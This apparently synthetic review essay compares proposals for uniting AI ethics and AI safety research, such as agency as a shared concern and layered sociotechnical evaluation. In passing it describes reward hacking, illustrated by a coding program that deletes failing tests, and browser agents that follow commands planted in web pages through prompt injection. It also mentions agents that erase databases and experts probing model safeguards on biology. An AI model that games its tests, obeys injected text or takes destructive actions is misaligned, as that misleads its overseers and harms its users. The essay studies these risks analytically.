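# Ways to unite AI ethics and AI safety: agency compared with layered evaluation, power and shared audits

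## The two research communities and what divides them

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that study harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability and transparency. They mainly study systems already in use and ask whom those systems harm. Researchers in AI safety work on alignment (getting a system to pursue what people want), robustness and catastrophic risk, and mainly study what more capable systems could do. The communities overlap, but they publish in different places, trust different kinds of evidence and disagree about which harms deserve attention and money.

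Since the late 2010s, several authors have tried to bring AI ethics and AI safety together. Each proposes a concept, cause or practice as common ground. The main candidates are the growing agency of AI systems, evaluation in layers from the model up to society, concentrated power and structural harm, and shared audits. Judging these proposals takes some knowledge of how the two communities work and why they disagree.

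### Origins, methods and evidence

AI safety grew out of speculation about machines that surpass humans. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that improve themselves leave human intelligence far behind. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how the idea lost standing as early predictions of human-level AI failed and most researchers turned to narrow applications. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived it in 2014. Two years later Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophers' worries into five engineering problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat that paper as the start of the technical agenda. They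 also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources and whose members often rank extinction risk among the most serious moral problems.

Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to different fields: critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the social science of how technical work gets done and whom it serves). AI ethics researchers studied algorithmic bias and asked who should answer for automated decisions.

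One problem from each field shows how their questions differ. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, drew attention to racial bias in software used to assess criminals in the United States. The bias led to harsher sentences for African Americans. An ethics researcher wants to know whose records went into such software, how its errors affect each group, whether a defendant can contest the score, and whether a court should use a score at all. The safety example is reward hacking, one of the five problems described in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A system that reward hacks scores well on its training objective in a way its designers didn't intend, as when a coding program told to make failing tests pass deletes the tests. A safety researcher wants to know how to write an objective that can't be exploited this way, how to detect the cheating, and what happens once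 the system is too capable for people to check its work.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a whole system of technology and institutions that perpetuates old inequities. Each diagnosis can also fit the other field's example. The biased risk score is a bad objective too, because it predicts something other than what justice requires, and in reward hacking we can ask who chose the reward. So the examples alone do not explain why the communities remain separate.

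The two communities' working habits explain more of the divide. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Ethics has two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both dating from 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its researchers often circulate new results as preprints and blog posts. Ethics researchers use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help shape it, and study working conditions and environmental impact. Safety researchers study mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a model), adversarial attacks, and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

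The two fields often use the same word for different purposes. An ethics researcher who asks for an explanation of an automated decision usually wants one that the person who received the decision can act on, while a safety researcher wants one that lets engineers monitor and control the system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference with "governance", which ethics papers treat mainly as a way of assigning liability and safety papers treat as a way of keeping systems reliable from design through use.

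Of the differences between the two communities, their standards of evidence contribute most to the quarrel. Ethics researchers rely on tangible harms and on structural accounts of how institutions produce them. Safety researchers reason from what a model can do, in experiments or in theory, to what a later model might do. Each side struggles to meet the other's standard, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to cite, and a history of discrimination does not reduce easily to a probability or a benchmark score. A reader who accepts only one standard will dismiss half the field as unserious before reading its papers.

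*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) compares the two communities more critically. It identifies extinction as the motivating risk for AI safety and inequity as the motivating risk for fair machine learning, the technical wing of AI ethics. In its account, safety researchers turn their concern into technical work on forecasting and value alignment, while fairness researchers turn theirs into work on fairness criteria and accountability. The paper criticises both groups for continuing to refine this work without re-examining the risks that motivated it.

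### Researchers who fit neither description

Many researchers fit neither description. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the vocabulary of their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The test is loose, since a single shared keyword is enough to classify someone as "mixed", but the result is still a reason not to sort individuals by label.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) makes the fullest case against the two-camp picture, arguing that real people mix positions from two caricatures. The stereotypical ethicist cares about bias and inequality, thinks the root of the problem is social, regards recent excitement about AI as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about human extinction, thinks the problem is technical, believes the excitement and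 suspects that competition between firms and states has already determined much of the outcome. But someone can fear uncontrollable AI and also think that the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. People also disagree about whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use, and many other groups (security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, people in poorer countries) have interests that neither caricature captures.

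The usual vocabulary deepens the divide. "Near-term" is a poor name for discrimination, which will last a long time, and it can sound like an accusation that people who work on the problem are short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction risks implies that a biased police tool is not a safety matter for the people it is used on.

Bristow and colleagues find real differences between the two communities and suggest that one root difference is a forecast. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will make it possible to build autonomous agents that people cannot control, while ethics researchers generally think this outcome is negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects views on how urgent the work is, how to divide money, and whether someone who talks about rogue AI is speaking in good faith. They also find a difference in values that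 would remain even if the two communities agreed on the forecast. Safety research mostly expresses a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, whereas ethics research gives priority to people who are already badly off.

Baum noticed an irony in that the same principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads some of them, once they extend it to everyone who will ever live, to treat racial bias as minor compared with the survival of the species.

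*Views on AI aren't binary* relies heavily on journalism, blogs and social media posts, and Bristow and colleagues withheld some references because of the topic's sensitivity. These sources suit an account of a public quarrel, but they are weaker support for the belief that most researchers favour bridging the divide.

Definitions deserve the same caution, because the choice of definition can determine whether the two fields appear divided. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On their view, fairness research is already safety research, and the two fields were never rivals. *Whose Safety?* (2026) limits the term to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because this narrower definition governs which risks trigger action under the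 safety frameworks of leading AI companies. Research on social bias in language models then falls under ethics almost automatically, and *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that this result partly follows from the definition itself. The broad definition may well be better, but adopting it would not by itself add any risks to those the companies' frameworks cover.

### The open letter of March 2023

The tension had existed among specialists for years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, brought it to the general public with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The more than 31,000 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a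 moratorium if the laboratories would not act.

The research cited in the letter's first footnote included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. She also said the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that served the institute's supporters, and added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Other critics likewise objected mainly that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little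 to damage the industry was already doing.

The two sides disagreed less about remedies than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Besides the pause, the signatories asked for independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, new regulators and ways of marking synthetic content. Bristow and colleagues say both communities support many of the same policies. The critics were disputing who gets to describe the danger and whose injuries count as part of it, and no list of policies would have settled those questions.

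Later that year Bender rejected even the word "schism", calling the framing ahistorical in a post that OODA Loop, a technology news site, reproduced. The word implies a group that was once united, so the two fields' separate origins give her objection some support. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes still unresolved debates on social media, at conferences, in preprints and in public wagers between researchers. It lists money and competition among the causes but does not present them as a sufficient explanation.

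### Two standing complaints

Ethics researchers complain that safety distracts from present harm. In a 2016 *New York Times* article that Baum quotes as typical, Crawford called warnings about superhuman machines a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". As Roytburg and Miller explain the argument, talent, funding and attention are finite, and work on improbable but enormous future risks uses them up. The people who lose out are disproportionately from marginalised groups, whose claims must wait until someone has dealt with those risks. The complaint therefore holds only if the pool is more or less fixed and safety draws from the share that ethics would otherwise get. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) thinks the perceived conflict over a fixed pool rests mostly on misunderstandings, and would rather see both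 communities oppose the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Other researchers have tried to measure the competition directly.

Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics gives engineers little they can implement, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. A team training a model can act on an instruction to equalise error rates between two groups. It is much less clear how the team should act on a call for justice or inclusivity, which does not specify a change to the model's architecture or training. Many ethics researchers look for the remedy in regulation, institutional governance and the participation of affected people, so the two sides disagree partly about who should address the problem. Bristow and colleagues also record a harsher charge from some safety researchers, that fixing algorithmic bias while ignoring uncontrollable AI amounts to rearranging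 deck chairs on the Titanic.

### Early proposals: near-term and long-term

Attempts at reconciliation began well before the letter, and the first of them distinguished the two sides by time horizon. Baum described two factions, "presentists" who wanted attention on existing AI and "futurists" who wanted it on radically transformative AI. He proposed dividing the field instead between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists who cared about those effects could then work together on professional norms, on technical research useful for any AI system, and on policy. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each group had reasons to read the other's work, because policies and collaborations formed now could shape long-term outcomes, and people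 working on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the distinction itself. They found four separate questions packed into it:

- how advanced the AI systems under study are;
- how far ahead the effects lie;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they could be.

All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of a near-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because they belonged to neither camp. They also showed how the labels lead to bad arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman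 AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

These proposals cleared up a confusion about time but did little to settle the argument about priorities. Baum looked for projects that required "no compromise or other sacrifice", which is a sensible place to start but gives no guidance when two projects compete for one grant. His presentists also differed from today's AI ethics community, since they included many engineers who had no interest in social questions. The arrangement was somewhat one-sided, because Baum expected that some people drawn in by present-day issues would reflect on the ethics of future generations and adopt long-term concerns, which a critic of AI safety could reasonably call recruitment.

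Prunkl and Whittlestone came closest to addressing the hard part of the divide. They suspected that the tension between working on what is certain and working on what is extreme might be a central driver of the split, and they allowed that moral disagreement lay underneath it, for instance over whether the worst-off have a special claim. Clearer language helps people see that disagreement, but a funder still has to decide what to do about it.

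### What a framing can join

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three meanings of "bridging". People may bridge research problems by finding questions that both fields need answered. They may bridge communities through shared institutions, meetings and careers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a recent attempt at this. Or they may try to bridge worldviews by reconciling the moral and political commitments behind each field's priorities.

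Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for bridging problems. They doubt that joining the communities or their philosophies is always feasible, and they are not sure it is desirable, because separate lines of inquiry can catch different mistakes. But they expect shared problems to draw the communities together later. This is plausible, though two groups can also work on the same problem for years without meeting.

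How far the two worldviews can converge depends on what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces disputes between opposing experts to their roots. In its debate on existential risk, the experts disagreed mainly about a forecast, namely whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Evidence can narrow that kind of disagreement. In a debate on artificial companionship, the experts differed over what human connection is, which no forecast would have settled. The dispute between ethics and safety appears to involve both kinds of disagreement, if Bristow and colleagues are right that the values differ independently of the forecast. Agreement about where AI is heading would then bring the two worldviews only part of the way together.

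A framing can therefore succeed in one sense and fail in another. Researchers might share an audit procedure while disagreeing about why it matters, an arrangement known as an incompletely theorised agreement. Four questions allow a fair comparison between framings that aim at such different things:

- What do its proponents say the two communities share? It may be a cause of harm, a method, an adversary or a policy, and the claim has to be specific enough to be wrong.
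- Which harms does it leave out? A description that fits everything gives no guidance, and one that fits only some harms will cost somebody their subject.
- Who has accepted it? Approval from authors who already work in both fields counts for less than use by people who had no prior wish to be united.
- What does each side concede? A concession is a priority, a claim or a share of resources that a community gives up by accepting the framing.

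The two communities could also make concessions that don't involve money. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers would like safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could admit this without changing their estimates of the danger, and might ask critics in return to stop treating those estimates as proof of bad faith.

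## Agency as the shared concern

One proposed common ground is agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals over time with little instruction or human mediation. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made the case for it in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, presented at the ethics conference FAccT three months after the open letter on pausing AI. They urged ethics researchers to anticipate harms from systems more agentic than those in use. The harms they listed included some already familiar to that audience, such as automated decisions that deprive people of a say, and some from AI safety, such as reward hacking.

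Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view, which they found in work on accountability, that developers fully control how their systems behave. One review they quote defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". This describes machine-learning systems poorly, because their developers supply a goal and a training procedure but don't write the steps the system will take. Such a system can do something nobody planned even if it has no bugs. Chan and colleagues do not suggest that these systems are conscious or morally responsible.

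### The four characteristics

On this account agency is not something a system simply has or lacks. Chan and colleagues name four characteristics, each a matter of degree, and count a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
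- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as though someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write up the results, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

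The contrast is sharper in shopping because money is involved. Suppose someone buys a television and the price then falls. With a search engine, the buyer has to think to check the price, compare shops, read the store's price-match policy and fill in the refund form. The engine may rank results to maximise some measure of user satisfaction, so it is somewhat goal-directed. But it responds only to queries, doesn't plan, and affects the purchase only through what the buyer does with the results.

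OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, do much more of this work. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can find that a television its user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the price-match policy and start a refund request "once you approve". The user specified neither the television nor the steps, so the degree of underspecification is high. The dot also keeps working for weeks towards the general aim of saving money. Dots can sign in to websites too, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. Their directness of impact is more limited, because American subscribers approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

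The approval step is a design decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability. It distinguishes five levels, from the user directing the work to the user only watching. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 30 deployed products. ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, had no such approval steps and worked alone once it had a task.

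### The argument and its first premise

Laid out in steps, the case for agency as a unifying framing runs as follows:

1. Agency comes in degrees.
2. Strong incentives lead developers to build and deploy systems with more of it.
3. More agency brings harms that are systemic (embedded throughout society), delayed (felt long after their cause) and disempowering (people lose the ability to govern themselves).
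4. Both communities already study harms of these kinds.
5. Agency is therefore common ground.

Chan and colleagues argue at length about degrees, incentives and harms. They cite research from both communities but leave the conclusion largely implicit.

The claim that agency comes in degrees is sound but less precise than it looks. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the field still has no accepted definition of an agent. They organise the research around five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. These overlap with Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, none of which corresponds directly to learning.

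A more serious difficulty is that a system can score high on one of the four characteristics and low on another. Chan and colleagues describe factory robots that work for long periods without an operator, but only within narrow limits, as autonomous but not agentic. They don't say how much directness would make up for a given lack of planning. We can rank a dot above a search engine because it scores higher on nearly every characteristic, but two systems that each lead on a different one may have no clear ranking.

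Rough tests of agency are still possible. Staufer and colleagues, drawing partly on the 2023 paper, included a product in their index only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. Chan and colleagues had also asked for ways to measure agency. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* offers a way to measure autonomy by scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent.

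### Human responsibility

Some critics object to calling AI systems agents because saying that "the agent" bought the wrong ticket leaves out the company that built it. Writers whom Chan and colleagues cite call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and the often exploited labour behind AI systems. Chan and colleagues share these worries but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who think a machine cannot possibly have agency will not notice when they are handing over their own. They separate agency from responsibility and compare the people behind a system to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also call for attention to the economic incentives and company cultures that shape what developers do.

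This is a good answer to the moral objection, since delegating a task does not excuse whoever delegated it. In practice, the comparison works best when there is one employer. Staufer and colleagues describe a product from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build their own agents. HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI the model and the customer the configuration. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so when something goes wrong, each party can plausibly blame another. A theory of agency does not settle who is to blame, although talk of agency did not create the problem.

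The vocabulary may matter less than the dispute suggests. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites Chan and colleagues on the urgency of the risks and keeps most of their concern, but it uses "autonomy" instead of "agency" because philosophers usually tie agency to mental states that AI systems are not known to have. Its lead author, Margaret Mitchell, also criticised the 2023 open letter.

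### Incentives and the charge of determinism

Chan and colleagues give five reasons to expect more agentic systems. Such systems save companies money, because by definition they need less human work and, when free to choose their own methods, may find better ones. The paper's example is AlphaGo, whose confusing 37th move helped it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Militaries fear falling behind their adversaries. Researchers, companies and states want the prestige. Regulation presented few barriers in 2023. Agency can also emerge unintentionally as general abilities improve.

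Critics could object that this forecast treats the path of technology as fixed and as the force that shapes society, a view called technological determinism. If more agentic AI is coming anyway, its developers have an excuse and regulators have little reason to act. Chan and colleagues reply that a researcher can campaign to ban a system while also studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They admit that such research might make the system seem inevitable, and recommend careful framing.

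Careful framing offers little protection. Their own list provides a better reply, since four of the five reasons are social and people could change them. Two later papers do treat agency as a choice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that write and run their own code beyond preset constraints. From the safety side, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which could speed up research and serve as a guardrail against agents that other people build. These papers are some of the best evidence that agency is a shared concern, because researchers from both communities ended up wanting less of it.

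How companies handle purchases also counts against determinism, because incentives pushed both OpenAI and Perplexity towards agents without determining how much control users would keep. Mitchell and colleagues reported in early 2025 that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could buy things autonomously, since an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. OpenAI has kept some of that caution in the approval step for dots, while Perplexity gave Comet no equivalent approval step.

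### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Another objection was that agents would fail too often to be worth deploying. A 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues had argued that many deployed AI systems don't work, and a system that chooses its own methods has more ways to go wrong. Chan and colleagues agreed about the failures but doubted they would prevent deployment, given the hype and the money already invested.

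They were right about deployment. In 2023 their example of a shopping agent was ACT-1, a system still in development that was supposed to find and buy an item from a single typed command. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents they studied were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. By December 2026 OpenAI was offering dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Coding agents have spread too: Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that show signs of their use is now over twice what it was in late 2025.

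*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that had the means to act unprompted but rarely did so. Instead, they asked their operators for detailed instructions, even after being told to act autonomously. Their scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the experimenters acknowledge that these bugs explain part of the passivity, but they didn't see agents act unprompted after fixing the setup either. This is a reason to be careful about inferring agency from a product's list of features. However, the result comes from one setup in early 2026, and Anthropic found signs of increasing autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of the company's coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users had been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle.

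Companies also released products even when safety information was missing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index, and no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. A company with an empty entry may still have run tests, but outsiders cannot check.

Chan and colleagues saw no clear possibility of regulation in the near future, but the EU's AI Act now requires that people keep meaningful control over high-risk systems. People may not exercise that control, however. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many focused on planning beforehand, then relied on the agreed plan or a set of passed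 tests instead of reading the code. One read and approved every line of serious work, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

So directness of impact depends partly on the user. The same agent acts more directly on the world when the person pressing its approval button has stopped reading. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so we cannot infer from the interviews how common it is to approve without reading. But the interviews show how a person can lose control of an agent while formally remaining in charge.

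The predictions about harm are harder to grade. The documented incidents are mostly immediate. Coding agents have deleted files and erased databases, and browser agents have followed commands hidden in the text of web pages, an attack called prompt injection. Many of these incidents are malfunctions, which Chan and colleagues distinguish from agency, but agency affects how much harm a malfunction can do. A chatbot's bad command does nothing until someone runs it, whereas an agent can run the command itself. Delayed and systemic harms would take longer to appear, and two years of widespread deployment is too short to confirm them or rule them out.

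### Which harms grow with agency

Chan and colleagues explain delayed harm most clearly with recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. A system trained only to predict the next click treats users' tastes as fixed, but one trained to maximise engagement over months can score higher by changing those tastes. No single recommendation looks harmful, and the designers never asked for manipulation, but the long planning horizon creates an incentive for it.

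Disempowerment could be just as gradual. Each organisation hands over a function because an agent does it more cheaply, and none of them considers its own decision a threat to self-government. Eventually a system might set tax policy through a long series of connected decisions, and explaining any one of them would not explain the whole plan. Citizens cannot meaningfully consent to a policy that nobody can explain to them. Chan and colleagues also expect agentic systems to concentrate power in the companies that build them, a harm that others use as the basis for a separate framing.

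Some of their evidence, however, does not concern agency. They cite a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States, and suspected effects of social media on mental health and polarisation, but they acknowledge that many of the social media harms do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. These cases show that algorithms can do slow, widespread damage, but not that more agency causes more of it.

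Mitchell and colleagues considered how 14 values fare as AI systems become more autonomous. They described five levels, from a system whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. In their assessment, risks to safety, privacy and security grow at each level. For efficiency and assistance, both benefits and risks grow. But risks to equity and sustainability are already present at the lowest level, because they come from the underlying model. The assessment relies on published research, product descriptions and argument, with no measurements of harm at each level. It supports only the narrower premise that greater agency makes some important harms worse.

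Both communities do already study such harms, but they tend to study them in different settings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers on agents tend to examine what happens when people interact with them, while safety papers tend to examine agents acting alone or with other agents. An ethics researcher studying a dot might ask whether users understand what they are approving, while a safety researcher might ask whether the dot would save money in ways its user would forbid. These questions complement each other, but the two fields rarely study them together. Of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified as engaging seriously with the other field or combining its concerns with their own, only six dealt with the collective safety of many AI systems.

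### Harms that need little agency

Some of the central concerns of AI ethics involve systems with hardly any agency. For example, an image generator might respond to a request for pictures of doctors by producing only men. The idea of underspecification helps a little here, because the request left the doctors' sex open and the system filled the gap with a stereotype. But the generator makes no plans, and a person decides what to do with the pictures. The harm comes from patterns in the training data and from repetition across many images.

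A focus on agency covers exploited data workers even less well. People who label training data for low pay, or who screen disturbing material, are harmed before anyone uses the system, and the harm is the same whether the product is a search engine or an autonomous agent. Chan and colleagues mention this labour, but mainly to point out that a system's apparent agency depends on it. A focus on agency also misses people whose data companies collected without consent, for the same reason.

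Energy use is less closely connected to agency. Agents can need a lot of computing power, and Ortiz reports that OpenAI first limited dots to its more expensive plan partly for that reason. But emissions and water use depend on the amount of computation, whatever its purpose, so a popular image generator could easily consume more than a rarely used agent.

The hardest case is a simple scoring model that denies people benefits. A welfare office might add up a few weighted facts about each applicant and automatically reject anyone below a cut-off. Officials specified every step, and the formula doesn't plan or learn. As with the factory robot, only its directness of impact is high. Yet a wrong rejection can leave a family without money for food, and they may have nobody to appeal to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list this lack of recourse among the concerns that appear almost exclusively in ethics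 papers.

Chan and colleagues suggest that society could set a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in consequential sectors such as health care, finance and criminal justice. If a government extended that rule to welfare, the scoring formula in the benefits case would fall well below the threshold. A more sophisticated system that investigated each applicant's circumstances might be forbidden, even if it made fewer mistakes.

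Chan and colleagues could fairly answer that they never meant agency to explain every harm. They present their work as a continuation of research on automated decisions, and they expect many of the harms of simpler systems to carry over to agents. An agent built on a biased model can act on the bias, so fairness research remains relevant to agents. But making agents safer does nothing for the family whom the formula rejected. This limit is acceptable in a paper about anticipating new dangers, but it becomes a problem when agency has to serve as the common ground for two communities, because ethics researchers would be accepting a scale on which several of their most serious cases rank near the bottom.

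The omissions point to different replacements for agency. Whether the scoring formula does harm depends on the office that uses it and on the applicant's chance to appeal, so assessing it means examining the people and institutions around it as well as the system itself. The data workers' situation depends on who controls AI production and who profits from it, which makes power a more natural starting point. Anyone who doubts that all these harms have a single cause has a reason to look for practices, such as audits, that both communities could use without agreeing on a cause.

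## Evaluation in layers, from the model to society

A second proposal for uniting the two communities would examine a system together with the people and institutions around it, as the welfare office's scoring formula requires. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose assessing each harm at three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind. They wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, but thought the framework might suit other kinds of AI.

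Layered evaluation comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between machines, people and organisations. Older safety engineering checked each component for ways it could fail and added up the results to assess the whole. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued that this method fails in complex systems, especially where people and software interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to study these interactions too. Evaluators can test a model on its own for false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and how clearly the product labels them. The damage to public knowledge depends partly on whether fact-checkers and other trusted sources exist.

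Layered evaluation also covers several harms that a focus on agency misses. Evaluators can measure a model's energy use at the capability layer, interview data workers about the disturbing material they see at the human interaction layer, and study a data centre's effect on the local water supply at the systemic impact layer.

### Hazardous biology at three layers

Biological weapons are a typical AI safety concern, so they are a fair test of a framework that gives so much weight to people and institutions. Weidinger and colleagues outline how to measure the risk from hazardous biological information at each layer.

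At the capability layer, evaluators check whether the model can produce such information. They can ask it a fixed set of questions, or have experts try to get round its safeguards. They can also measure related skills. One task in LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024, is to correct errors in laboratory instructions. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on this task, against about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. This score measures how well the model troubleshoots on paper, not what a novice could do with its help.

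That question belongs to the human interaction layer, where Weidinger and colleagues suggest two measurements. The first is how likely someone who uses the model as a laboratory assistant is to follow its instructions and accidentally make something dangerous. The second is how much friction malicious users encounter when they try to misuse the model. An experimenter could give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills and let half of them use the model. If 5% of the unaided group finished, the model's knowledge would make little practical difference if 6% of the aided group finished, and a large difference if 40% did.

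At the systemic impact layer, researchers would model how a biohazard made with the information might spread. Weidinger and colleagues give no further detail, but the results would presumably depend on how carefully suppliers screen orders for genetic material and how quickly health authorities notice an outbreak.

The three results can conflict. A model might answer the questions very well and still be of little use to novices, or it might give only modest help, but in a country where nobody screens orders. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and Weidinger and colleagues don't rank the layers by importance.

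### The argument for a shared scheme

Weidinger and colleagues say explicitly that their approach "accommodates risks that are of concern to both research communities" and can therefore help coordinate the two communities' work. Their case rests on three premises:

1. A system's capabilities do not settle how much harm it does.
2. Context helps to settle it, including who uses the system, for what purpose and within which institutions.
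3. Both points are as true of extreme risks as they are of bias.

They add that the two kinds of risk are converging, because both now arise from similar technology and on similar timescales. The same language model can repeat a stereotype and explain a dangerous experiment.

Testing a model's capabilities is clearly not enough to show how it will affect users. A test may draw out stereotypes that users of the product never see, and a model that passes may still work badly for speakers of a dialect the test didn't include.

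The importance of context is less certain for extreme risks. A model that only answers questions can contribute to an outbreak only if someone with a laboratory uses its answers. An agent that can buy materials and hire people supplies some of that context itself. Context still matters, since somebody gave the agent a means of payment. But a safety researcher could reasonably argue that beyond some level of capability, there are too many dangerous settings to examine one at a time.

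Timing is a more serious weakness in the step from the premises to a shared scheme. If a hiring tool discriminates, researchers can discover this in a trial and the developer can correct it for later applicants, although the trial's victims are still harmed. But nobody can wait for a field study of an engineered pandemic. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that some effects appear only once a system is in wide use. They cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that evaluation has more power to shape a technology early on but gives more accurate information later. They propose evaluating repeatedly and, before release, relying on forecasts, simulations and comparisons with similar technologies.

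Releasing a system in stages also helps, but much more with common harms than with rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people try a model and no serious incident occurs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 users, which would mean up to 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. A company might accept that many rude answers, but even one release of a pandemic pathogen would be too many.

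For bias, the systemic impact layer can draw on records of what happened to people, but for catastrophes it has to rely on forecasts and simulations, which many ethics researchers distrust. The two communities could therefore use the same scheme and still reject each other's evidence. The premises support a more modest conclusion, that a shared scheme can help both communities see which questions about a harm remain unanswered. It doesn't settle how to weigh a measured injustice against a forecast disaster. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that every evaluation involves value judgements about which harms to measure and what counts as safe enough. They want legitimate processes, such as democratic institutions or deliberation with affected groups, to set the thresholds.

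### What evaluators have measured

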